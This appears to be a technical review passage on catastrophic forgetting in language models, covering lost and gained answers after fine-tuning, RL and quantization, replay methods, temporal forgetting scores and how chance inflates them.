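A program marks a multiple-choice test by searching each response for the letter of the chosen option. If it finds none, it marks the answer wrong, even if the model gave the correct answer in another form. Fine-tuning often changes how a model writes, so the program can mark a question right before fine-tuning and wrong afterward even if the model has lost no knowledge.

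Harmon and colleagues found several such cases by reading the responses. Models trained on code sometimes stored the correct answer in a variable and then wrote a command to print it. When the options were numbers, some gave the number instead of the letter. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct sometimes ignored the requested format or produced random text in several languages. Its loss of 21.4% was one of the largest in the study.

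Prompts caused a similar problem. The researchers first tested pretrained models with the prompt they used for models that follow instructions, and the code versions of Qwen2.5 appeared to have forgotten a great deal. When asked who had been president of the United States, for example, such a model might give a response followed by code, with the answer somewhere in the output. Adding worked examples to the prompt removed much of the apparent forgetting, so the researchers used them for all pretrained models.

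The researchers told instruction-following models exactly how to format the last line, down to capital letters and trailing spaces. They also had another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, extract the answers from the responses. This reduced the losses of outliers such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct but left the overall trends unchanged. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct could see the correct answers, which might have led it to credit some wrong responses, but that would probably have affected more models than the outliers.

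In one experiment in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on medical exam questions, and its accuracy on 512 arithmetic word problems fell from 78.3% to 19.5%. The marking program found no valid number in 92 of the responses before training and in 303 afterwards. Among the responses it could read, accuracy fell from about 95% to 48%. Unreadable answers therefore explain a large part of the fall, but the model also got many more of the readable ones wrong.

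Harmon and colleagues' tables contain another sign that some losses were not permanent. The figures below are the share of "Knowledge" questions that Qwen2.5 answered correctly without guessing as a pretrained model, after instruction tuning, and then after the s1.1 reasoning training.

| Size | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | After s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.4% | 52.5% | 59.3% |
| 14B | 76.9% | 57.9% | 69.0% |
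| 32B | 69.4% | 61.3% | 71.2% |

A small set of reasoning examples could hardly have retaught the models general knowledge, so they had probably kept some of the knowledge they seemed to have lost. But the tables don't show which questions the models got right again, and some of the improvement may be in counting objects, which reasoning training could plausibly improve.

An unreadable answer can still be a problem for users. Software designed to read a single letter will fail if it receives a block of code, even if the code contains the right answer. But this failure can be fixed with a different prompt or a better marking program, while a forgotten fact may require more training.

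### Why released models differ from controlled experiments

Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between SFT and RL, although Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues had found a large one. Their tables include two cases in which an SFT model and an RL model began from the same original:

| Original model | Version | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B (RL) | 5.4% | 10.3% |
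| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (SFT) | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (RL) | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (SFT) | 8.7% | 14.3% |

The 32B models had almost the same results, while the RL version of the 7B model did much worse than the SFT version. But the RL version often ignored the requested format, and Harmon and colleagues limited its responses to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 32,768 for most models.

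Released models differ in many ways, including training data, learning rate and length of training. A developer may also use SFT before RL, so a model classified as an RL model could have lost answers during either stage. Some labels are also uncertain. Harmon and colleagues describe OpenThinker3 as an SFT model in one part of the paper and as an RL model in another.

Developers can also try many settings, discard the versions that forgot too much and release only the best one. A method that easily causes forgetting in an experiment with fixed settings may therefore look harmless among released models. This could also help explain why Harmon and colleagues found mostly low or moderate losses, while many experiments on forgetting report severe ones.

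The two kinds of evidence are compatible, since careful tuning can bring SFT close to RL. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the range of the training data matters more than the method. Their results fit this, but the models differ in ways that make it hard to compare SFT with RL or to isolate the effect of the data.

### Controlled experiments that count lost answers

Cho and colleagues trained their own models and compared answers to the same questions before and after. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on just 256 medical exam questions. They then tested it on school science, common-sense reasoning about pronouns, common sense about physical objects, and arithmetic word problems, with 512 questions in each test.

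On average over two training runs, the model lost 3.56% of the answers (about 73 of 2,048) and gained 3.61% (about 74), a net change of +0.05 points. For the three multiple-choice tests, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so random sampling did not cause the flips. They did not correct for lucky guesses, which matter because two of the tests have only two options.

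In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 examples of C-STANCE, a task of judging the attitude expressed in Chinese texts. They repeated this with five learning rates. The last three columns show results on the four other tests.

| Learning rate | Change on new task | Average change | Worst change on one test | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | +12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97.0% |
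| 0.0000003 | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 94.7% |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 89.6% |
| 0.000003 | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82.2% |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 32.9% |

At the second-highest learning rate, the model's average accuracy fell by only three percentage points, but it incorrectly answered nearly 18% of the questions it had originally got right. At the highest rate, it got two-thirds of them wrong, and the damage was obvious from its average accuracy.

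In another experiment, the same model scored about 68% on these four tests before training. If it started from the same level here, about 2% of all its answers went from right to wrong at the lowest learning rate, 12% at the second-highest and 46% at the highest. On that assumption, the fall in average accuracy was roughly a twentieth, a quarter and three-fifths of these losses, respectively.

The two measures come closer together as the damage increases because a badly damaged model rarely gets a question right that it previously got wrong. It can still guess some of these questions correctly, especially on two-option tests, so the measures don't match completely. Guessing also affects retention. Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.3% on the pronoun test in the other experiment, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so many of its "retained" answers there may never have reflected any understanding.

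The lowest learning rate gave both the best result on the new task and the highest retention. This agrees with Joshi and colleagues' finding that well-chosen settings can prevent most forgetting. However, Cho and colleagues had only two runs at each rate, and the gain at the second-lowest rate varied widely between the two runs.

One round of training can also lower accuracy on one benchmark and raise it on another, while some answers on both change from correct to incorrect. In *Synthesis by Design*, training Qwen-2-7B on 39,000 mathematics problems and solutions lowered its accuracy on MATH but raised it on GSM8K, from 67.6% to 78.0%. The model's answers to 2.5% of the GSM8K questions still changed from correct to incorrect, so its answers to about 13% must have changed from incorrect to correct.

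One of the lost answers was to a problem that involved finding f(5), given that f(x + y) = f(x) × f(y) and f(2) = 9. The original model treated f as an exponential function, worked out that f(x) = 3^x and correctly answered 243. The fine-tuned model tried to combine smaller values of f, got f(3) wrong and answered 81. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the model less likely to use general mathematical knowledge. This example fits their idea, but a single wrong answer could also be an ordinary mistake.

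A model can lose many correct answers even when training improves it overall. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining six models on web pages collected after each model's original data ended. They then asked the models about older and newer events. On true-or-false questions about older events, OLMo2-7B lost 9.3% of the answers and gained 26.0%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.5% and gained 8.2%.

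Öncel and colleagues acknowledge that many answers were lost but conclude that the training did not cause catastrophic forgetting, which is reasonable if the term means a marked fall in accuracy. Chance seriously complicates these results, though, because a model that guessed at every true-or-false question both times would lose 25% of the answers. On the multiple-choice questions about older events, the same two models lost 5.7% and 3.7%. The correct answers were also unevenly split between the options, so a model could have gained accuracy just by choosing the more common option more often.

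### Replay and retention

Öncel and colleagues think accuracy on older events generally rose because much of the new training data came from web addresses that earlier collections had already covered. The models may therefore have seen old material again, which would be a form of unplanned replay.

Replay probably protects the material it includes. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to match biological terms to their catalogue numbers. Of the terms it already knew, the model was 90% less likely to forget those in the training data than those left out. But developers can't include everything a model knows, so it matters whether replay also protects abilities it doesn't cover.

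Cho and colleagues tested this with examples the model generated itself. (The "self-preservation" in their title means keeping abilities during training, not resisting being switched off.) Before fine-tuning, they made a fixed copy of the model and had it write questions and answers in the style of four familiar benchmarks, covering general knowledge, arithmetic, common sense and reading. They fine-tuned the model on a mix of these and examples of the new task, then tested it on the same four tests as before, none of which the copy had imitated.

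For Qwen3-4B trained on C-STANCE, the results over five runs were:

| Training | Gain on new task | Average change on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | +27.8 | −4.3 |
| Replay of one benchmark | +27.7 | −4.0 |
| Replay of four, real examples | +27.9 | +0.9 |
| Replay of four, generated examples | +27.9 | +1.1 |

Replaying examples from one benchmark made little difference, but replaying examples from four prevented the average fall in accuracy without reducing what the model learned. The generated examples worked about as well as real ones, even though nobody had checked their answers. This is useful for developers who want to fine-tune a model but don't have its original training data.

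The researchers measured retention in a similar experiment with medical questions. They compared generated replay of all four benchmarks with replay of either half.

| Model | Retention, better half | Retention, all four |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.3% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Using all four helped at every size and reduced the gain on the medical questions by at most 0.6 points compared with no replay. But the models still lost between 4% and 11% of the answers they had originally got right, even though Cho and colleagues found that average accuracy on these tests rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points with the same training settings. A developer who checked only the average would therefore have thought replay had solved the problem.

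Cho and colleagues also tested whether the model could choose which two of the four benchmarks to replay. When Qwen3-4B had a description and some examples of the new task, retention was 95.7% with its choice, compared with 92.9% with a random choice. The smaller models did no better than random selection. The researchers used the same model to choose the benchmarks, write the examples and learn the task, so it is unclear which of these roles made the 4B model more successful.

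Replay has a bigger downside when the total number of training examples is fixed, because it takes the place of examples from the new task. In a small experiment with Qwen3-4B, the researchers replaced 59 of 256 medical examples with replay. On three of the other tests, the share of initially correct answers that the model lost fell from 5.7% to 3.5%, but its gain on the medical questions fell from 1.2 to 0.5 points. Some of the reduction in forgetting may have come from training less on the new task. With only two runs and such small gains, the experiment can't show whether replay was a better way to reduce forgetting than using fewer examples or a lower learning rate.

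## Following the same questions through training

Researchers test a model's checkpoints on the same questions to find answers that the model learned during training and then lost. An early study of this kind used image classifiers.

### Pictures that a network forgets

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, trained networks from scratch to classify pictures. The networks saw the same labelled pictures many times in random order. Each time a picture came up, the researchers recorded whether the network classified it correctly. They counted a "forgetting event" when the network got a picture wrong after getting it right the time before. One picture can have several such events if the network relearns it in between.

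The networks learned 91.7% of 60,000 handwritten digits and never forgot them in any of five training runs. The figure was 31.3% for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and 7.6% for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and fewer pictures per class.

The pictures that the networks forgot most often looked unusual for their class or had the wrong label. When Toneva and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% of CIFAR-10, the network either never learned each mislabelled picture or forgot it at least once. A network trained without the 30% of CIFAR-10 pictures that were forgotten least often did about as well on new pictures as one trained on the full set.

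To see how much of this was chance, the researchers applied scrambled versions of the real updates to a copy of the network, which forgot no picture more than twice. This is a weak control, because a network that learns nothing has few correct answers to forget. The agreement between separate training runs is better evidence. The number of forgetting events per picture had an average correlation of 0.89 between runs, so which pictures a network forgets depends mostly on the pictures.

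Unlike the forgetting in the 1989 addition experiment, this forgetting happened without any change in the training data. But Toneva and colleagues tested the network on its training pictures, while studies of language models mostly use questions that are not in the training data.

### The Lost Score in 13 released models

Li and colleagues first compared 13 released reasoning models with the models they were developed from, as in the comparison for S1.1-3B. They tested both versions on MATH-500, OlympiadBench (harder competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (198 difficult science questions with four options each). The Lost Score is the number of lost answers as a share of all questions.

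The average score over the three benchmarks ranged from 6.1% to 16.0%, with a mean of 9.5%. The table gives some individual results, and its last column is derived from the change in accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | Before | After | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 48.3% | 48.4% | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| S1.1-7B, MATH-500 | 76.0% | 76.8% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| Still-1.5B, GPQA | 35.4% | 34.8% | 17.2% | 16.6% |
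| OpenR1-Qwen-7B, OlympiadBench | 42.5% | 56.6% | 9.2% | 23.3% |
| OpenThinker-32B, MATH-500 | 81.6% | 91.4% | 2.8% | 12.6% |

Li and colleagues summarize this as losses of 6.1% to 16% despite better overall performance. Most of the models did improve overall, but the two with the highest average Lost Scores, S1.1-1.5B and S1.1-3B, became less accurate on all three benchmarks.

GPQA also raises the averages a lot. The mean Lost Score was 6.0% on MATH-500, 7.8% on OlympiadBench and 14.8% on GPQA, where most of the original models scored about a third and so must have guessed often. Harmon and colleagues' correction for lucky guesses reduces the GPQA mean to 2.3%. The correction may be too large if the models repeated some of their guesses after training, but the GPQA losses are poor evidence of forgetting either way. The losses on the two mathematics benchmarks don't have this problem.

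### Eight checkpoints of the same model

In the second part of the study, Li and colleagues did the fine-tuning themselves. They started with the pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B and 7B parameters and a 7B version specialised in mathematics. They trained each one with GRPO and, separately, with SFT, on 4,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a 32B model wrote the solutions and the researchers kept only the correct ones. They saved eight checkpoints in each run and tested each one with greedy decoding.

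They define two measures:

- The Ever Correct Score is the share of all questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly.
- The Temporal Forgetting Score is the share that some checkpoint answered correctly and the final model did not.

The final model is one of the checkpoints, so the second score equals the first score minus the final model's accuracy. The original model is not a checkpoint, so a problem that only it solved counts towards the Lost Score but not towards temporal forgetting.

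| Model and training | MATH-500, final | Ever correct | Forgotten | GPQA, final | Ever correct | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% |
| 7B, SFT | 69.8% | 86.6% | 16.8% | 25.3% | 81.4% | 56.1% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 55.6% | 73.0% | 17.4% | 26.8% | 72.3% | 45.5% |
| 1.5B, SFT | 36.2% | 66.0% | 29.8% | 13.1% | 65.1% | 52.0% |
| Math-7B, GRPO | 79.8% | 86.2% | 6.4% | 32.8% | 71.7% | 38.9% |
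| Math-7B, SFT | 76.4% | 90.4% | 14.2% | 30.8% | 79.8% | 49.0% |

On OlympiadBench, the Temporal Forgetting Score was between 15.0% and 19.0%. The 7B model solved two of the 30 AIME 2024 problems before GRPO and two at the end, but seven at one checkpoint or another. Answers often changed more than once. During this run, 32.3% of the OlympiadBench questions went from correct to incorrect at least once between neighbouring checkpoints.

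In the abstract of their first version, Li and colleagues understate their result. They write that 6.4% to 56.1% of the final errors had been correct at an earlier checkpoint, but by their own definition these are shares of all questions. Dividing each figure by the final error rate gives the share of errors, which runs from 17% to 75% across the three benchmarks. The mathematics model trained with GRPO ended with 20.2% of MATH-500 wrong, so its 6.4% is 32% of its errors. The 7B model trained with SFT ended with 74.7% of GPQA wrong, so its 56.1% is 75% of its errors.

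### How high the score goes without any forgetting

The largest Temporal Forgetting Scores all come from GPQA, where random guessing can produce scores that high. A model that picked one of four options at random at each of eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 90% of the questions. At the last checkpoint it would be right on 25%, so its Temporal Forgetting Score would be 65%, although none of its correct answers came from knowledge. The six trained models were right at least once on 65% to 81% of the questions, and their Temporal Forgetting Scores were between 39% and 56%. The 7B model trained with SFT finished with 25.3% accuracy, almost exactly what random guessing would give, and its Ever Correct Score of 81.4% is about what six independent guesses per question would give.

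The 1.5B model trained with SFT scored 13.1%, which is worse than guessing. A model can only score below chance if it often fails to give a readable answer or has a systematic bias toward wrong options. In either case, its score is not a good measure of how much science knowledge it lost.

Lucky guesses hardly matter in free-form mathematics, and the range there is lower: 6.4% to 29.8% on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. But random variation between tries can still raise the score. Suppose a model's chance of success on a problem is p at every checkpoint, so that training changes nothing. The chance that it is wrong at the end is 1 − p, and the chance that it is wrong all eight times is (1 − p)⁸. The problem therefore counts as forgotten with probability

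(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

| Chance of success at every checkpoint | Lost between two versions | Forgotten over eight checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 9% | 47% |
| 25% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 10% |

Problems that the model rarely solves contribute most of the difference. They seldom count as lost between two versions, because the first version has to solve them by chance, but over eight checkpoints one chance success is enough. Problems that the model solves about 26% of the time inflate the score most. That rate is coincidentally close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

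Li and colleagues do not report rerunning an unchanged checkpoint to see how much its greedy answers vary. Reruns by Xu and colleagues, in which up to 8.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 problems flipped, allow a rough estimate. If all of those flips came from problems the model solves half the time, eight checkpoints would give a Temporal Forgetting Score of about 8%, or about 14% if they came from problems it solves a quarter of the time. The typical score Li and colleagues found on MATH-500 was around 16%. Qwen3-8B is a different model, so this is only an indication, but chance could explain half or more of the mathematics result.

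The temporal forgetting score also depends on the number of checkpoints. Adding a checkpoint can turn a "never correct" question into an "ever correct" one, but not the reverse, so for a given final model the score can only rise or stay the same. A researcher who saves 80 checkpoints will usually find more temporal forgetting than one who saves eight from the same training run. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same number of checkpoints.

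### Success rates instead of single answers

The obvious remedy is to ask each question many times at each checkpoint and follow the success rate. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, did this and show that the scores from *Temporal Sampling* are a special case of their own measures, provided that the original model counts as a checkpoint. For each problem, they take the highest success rate at any checkpoint so far. The rise from the original rate to this peak is the "attained gain", and the fall from the peak to the current rate is the "unrecovered loss". If a model's success rate on a problem goes from 20% to 70% and then down to 50%, the gain is 50 points and the loss is 20. Averaged over all problems:

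change in accuracy = attained gain − unrecovered loss

Measured success rates are still noisy, so the highest of several tends to be too high. Shen and colleagues point out that this can make a model appear to forget even when it never gets worse. They therefore randomly split the answers at each checkpoint into two halves. They use one half to pick the best checkpoint and the other to measure its success rate, then swap the halves and average the results. Lucky answers in the half used for picking no longer inflate the measurement. If anything, the estimate is now too low on average, because the selected checkpoint may not be the best.

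Several models were trained with GRPO and tested on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. The figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Task and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Unrecovered loss with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5 | 23.1 | 17.2 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 12.3 | 19.7 | 15.1 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
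| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 34.4 | 28.2 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 32.2 | 63.0 | 38.7 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5 | 93.4 | 92.6 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

This is much better evidence of forgetting than the Temporal Forgetting Score. The 8B model gained 28 points on mathematics when each problem is measured at its own peak, but kept only 11 of them. The losses are also about as large as many of the Temporal Forgetting Scores on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, so some of the temporal forgetting in mathematics is probably real. It is hard to say how much, because the models, problems and lengths of training differ.

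The losses in the table show RL causing forgetting on the task the model is learning, even though average accuracy on that task rose every time. Other experiments found that RL protects earlier abilities, but they measured average accuracy on other tasks.

One explanation is that GRPO compares answers within a group, so a problem that the model always or never solves provides no learning signal. As the model changes, it learns from a different set of problems, and nothing preserves its old answers. To test the effect of this changing order, Shen and colleagues saved the above-average answers from GRPO runs and used them for SFT, once in the order the model had produced them and once shuffled. The unrecovered loss was greater with the original order in all six comparisons. For Llama3.2-3B on programming, it was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one.

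Only the order differed, so the order must have caused the extra forgetting. Mixing old and new material also reduced forgetting in the 1989 addition experiment. A developer can't shuffle answers that the model hasn't written yet, but can replay earlier ones. Replaying correct answers cut the losses by about half to three quarters, as the last column of the table shows. For the 8B model, it also raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%.

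### Problems that a model had mastered

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, make a related criticism of testing a model with one answer per problem. If a model goes from solving a problem in all 16 attempts to solving it in 12 of 16, comparing one answer before with one after will usually miss the decline. They call a problem "mastered" when every answer in its group is correct, and track it afterwards.

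Two of their results look stronger than they are. During GRPO training of an 8B model that handles images and text, accuracy on the validation problems levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept climbing, to about 190 of the roughly 500 it had ever solved. However, the number ever solved can only grow. While accuracy is level, each problem solved for the first time adds one to the "once solved, now wrong" count, and random variation alone would keep producing first-time solutions.

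In 21% of 1,275 later reviews of mastered training problems, the model got at least one of its eight answers wrong. A model whose true success rate had stayed at 97% would do this about as often.

In another experiment, Qin and colleagues had a model review the same mastered problems, starting from the same checkpoint, either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The longer the delay, the fewer problems stayed mastered compared with immediate review. This result is harder to attribute to chance because random variation affects both groups equally, though extra practice in the immediate-review group could account for part of the gap. Qin and colleagues used this finding to build a training method that puts mastered problems back into about 2% of the training data. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 64.1%, compared with 60.3% for GRPO.

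*RLoop* (2025) compared many pairs of checkpoints from RL training and measured how often the earlier one could solve a problem that the later one could not. The rates often exceeded 10% and reached 35%, with the highest mainly between distant checkpoints. Chance may account for much of the forgetting between neighbouring checkpoints, but not for the increase with distance, because chance alone would make neighbouring checkpoints disagree as often as distant ones.

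### Temporal Sampling

If different checkpoints solve different problems, a developer can sample answers from several of them, a method Li and colleagues call Temporal Sampling. For example, the developer could draw eight answers from each of the last eight checkpoints instead of 64 from the final model.

A common measure for repeated attempts is Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Let rⱼ be the success rate of checkpoint j on a problem, and kⱼ the number of answers drawn from it. The probability that all the answers are wrong is the product of (1 − rⱼ)^kⱼ over the t checkpoints, so for one problem:

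Pass@k|t = 1 − (1 − r₁)^k₁ × (1 − r₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − rₜ)^kₜ

The benchmark score is the average over all problems. When t = 1, every answer comes from the final model, and the formula gives ordinary Pass@k.

Li and colleagues tested the method on the 7B model trained with GRPO. Drawing 64 answers per problem from eight checkpoints beat drawing them all from the final model by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 and 4 on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, five answers from different checkpoints did as well as 64 from the final model, with a Pass@k of 22.5%. The tests are small, though. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a 19-point difference is about six problems.

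Unlike a rise in the Temporal Forgetting Score, this gain does not arise by chance just from adding checkpoints. If all eight checkpoints had the same success rate on each problem, the formula would give the same result for eight as for one. The gain is therefore good evidence that the checkpoints differ, and that the final model gives some correct answers less often than earlier ones did.

A higher score from mixing different checkpoints' answers is weak evidence that training made the model forget more than it learned, because mixing can help even when no checkpoint is better than another. Suppose an early checkpoint solves problem A half the time and problem B never, while a late one solves B half the time and A never. With 64 answers per problem from either checkpoint alone, one of the two problems is almost certainly solved. With 32 per problem from each, both almost certainly are. In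 general, if each checkpoint supplies an equal share of the answers, the mixed score is never below the average of the checkpoints' separate scores for the same total number of answers.

The gains also don't show that the model learned the forgotten answers during fine-tuning. Those answers may come from abilities it already had. RL often makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve fairly often, while it loses rare solutions to others. In the mathematics experiment by Shen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a single try rose from 15.5% to 23.1%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 tries (Pass@64) fell from 63.6% to 54.0%. For Llama3.2-3B, Pass@64 fell by 17.5 points. On logic puzzles, Pass@64 rose from 76.4% to 98.0%, so the loss doesn't happen on every task.

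Early checkpoints are closest to the original model and may have kept more of its range. Testing whether mixing checkpoints adds anything beyond that would require drawing all 64 answers from the original model, or from each earlier checkpoint separately. Li and colleagues compare their method with the final checkpoint and with a mixture of three different models. Their method beat the mixture when the most common answer decided the result, but that comparison doesn't answer the question.

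To benefit from a higher Pass@64, a user has to know which of the 64 answers is right. The results for majority voting are more useful because this method picks the most common answer. Using eight checkpoints raised its accuracy by more than 8 points on AIME 2024, from 13% to over 21%, and by more than 7 on each of the other two tests. Rare correct answers can't explain these gains, because the right answer wins the vote only if it is more common than any wrong one. But the gains come from one training run, and 8 points on AIME 2024 are two or three problems.

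Temporal Sampling also requires the developer to keep and run several copies of the model. Li and colleagues reduced the storage by fine-tuning small adapters instead of all the weights, and using eight adapter checkpoints again did better than using only the last one. Temporal Sampling does not reduce forgetting in the final model, whereas replay during training can prevent some of it.

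## Answers that change when a model is updated or compressed

Answers also flip when a developer compresses a model without teaching it anything new, as Kübler and colleagues found with Llama 3.1. The usual method is quantization, which saves memory by storing the model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared six kinds of quantization on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. There were hardly any flips with only one method, which stored each weight in 8 bits and left the rest of the calculation at 16 bits. Most of the tests did not use random sampling, so it could not have caused the flips on those tests.

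Harder tests had more flips. With one 4-bit method, 8% to 16% of answers flipped on MMLU, compared with 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of common sense about physical objects. Flips on MMLU also rose steadily as the researchers removed more of a Llama 2 model's final layers or set more of its weights to zero, while accuracy barely changed.

Dutta and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in 80 short conversations. Compressed models with many flips wrote significantly worse replies than the originals, even though their accuracy was stable. In *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), quantization also changed models' answers at every level of precision, often with little effect on accuracy.

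### Near-ties

A model gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. The margin, m, is the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. It is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. If compression changes the margin by d, the model's answer switches between right and wrong when m + d has the opposite sign to m.

Here is an invented example with four questions:

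| Correct answer's score | Best wrong answer's score | Margin before | Change | Margin after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +2.5 | Kept |
| 3.1 | 2.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Lost |
| 2.6 | 2.9 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | Gained |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | +0.5 | −2.5 | Never correct |

Accuracy is 50% before and after, but two of the four answers changed. Every margin moved by the same amount, and only the answers that had been nearly tied changed.

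Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between a model's top two options. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, answers changed most often on MMLU questions where the gap had been small before compression. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) likewise found that responses changed more often when the model had been uncertain about them.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, turned the idea into a formula. They studied reward models, which score responses so that developers can train a model or choose among its answers. In each test, the reward model had to prefer the better of two responses. If quantization adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the margin, then:

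chance of a flip = Φ(−|m|/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a flip is 50% for an exact tie, 16% when the margin equals σ and 2.3% when it equals 2σ. Across 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, 89% to 100% of flips occurred at margins below 2σ.

The formula overestimated the number of flips in all 30 cases, usually by 20% to 45%. When the researchers used ordinary language models as judges instead, the formula underestimated the number in two of six cases, once predicting that 24% of decisions would flip when 38% did. The margin is therefore a good guide to which decisions are at risk, but the normal distribution is less reliable for estimating how many will change.

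Small models' decisions change more easily because more of them are near-ties. With the same 4-bit method, 24.9% of a 0.6B reward model's decisions had margins below 2σ, compared with 7.0% for an 8B model from the same family. This may also help explain why larger models generally lost fewer answers in the comparisons by Harmon and colleagues, although fine-tuning disturbs a model differently than compression does.

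Near-ties also matter for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 already tended to invent plausible names for tools that didn't exist, and that quantization made this worse. The study attributes this to the model having often rated the real name only slightly above an invented one.

### Why gains can nearly match losses

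Dutta and colleagues found it puzzling that compressed models gained about as many correct answers as they lost. On a four-option test, any change to a correct answer is a loss, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer is a gain. A model that scores above 50% also has more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

Compression changes wrong answers more often than correct ones. When Llama 2 70B was quantized to 4 bits, 13.2% of its originally wrong MMLU answers changed, compared with 5.0% of its correct ones. Before quantization, the average gap in probability between the top two options was 0.43 for wrong answers and 0.76 for correct ones, so more of the wrong answers were near-ties.

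When a wrong answer changes, it becomes correct more often than the one time in three expected at random. Dutta and colleagues call the odds slightly higher than random, but their figures suggest about one in two. They report that counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the number of flips on MMLU by 43%. If gains equal losses, then for every 100 flips there are 50 gains and another 43 wrong-to-wrong changes. So 50 of the 93 changed wrong answers, or 54%, became correct. This makes sense if the correct option is often the runner-up, because a small disturbance can only promote an option that was already close.

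Accuracy can look stable even when gains don't closely match losses. If the 70B model started with 600 of 1,000 questions right, it would lose 30 (5.0%) of its correct answers and change 53 (13.2%) of its 400 wrong ones. It would gain 18 correct answers if one in three of those changes were to the right answer, and 29 if 54% were. Even with a gain of only 18, accuracy would fall by 1.2 points, which is within the two-point range that Dutta and colleagues treat as negligible.

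In the reward model study, the closest match between losses and gains was 60 losses and 59 gains out of 2,985 decisions. The original model was right on 88.4% of them, so about 2% of its correct decisions and 17% of its wrong ones changed. Each decision was between two responses, so changing a wrong decision always made it correct. Even so, losses outnumbered gains in all 24 combinations of model and method on this benchmark, in one case by 142 to 43. Gains therefore don't necessarily offset losses, and heavier damage usually lowers average accuracy as well.

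Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured changes in the most probable next word across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. When the top two words were nearly tied, compression reduced the leader's margin about as often as it increased it. The share of top words that changed was close to the total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in the words' probabilities), with a typical ratio of 1.05.

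The number of changes was a poor predictor of lost accuracy, though. Two ways of removing weights from Gemma 3 4B changed nearly the same share of words on a mathematics benchmark, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. Counting changes shows how much a compressed model's output differs from the original's, but an evaluator still has to measure accuracy to find out whether the model got worse.

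### How new facts affect similar old ones

Fine-tuning also changes margins, but it affects some questions much more than others. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 factual questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it could not. Accuracy on other facts the model knew before training first rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the unfamiliar facts, accuracy ended at 96%, which shows that learning new facts had caused the fall.

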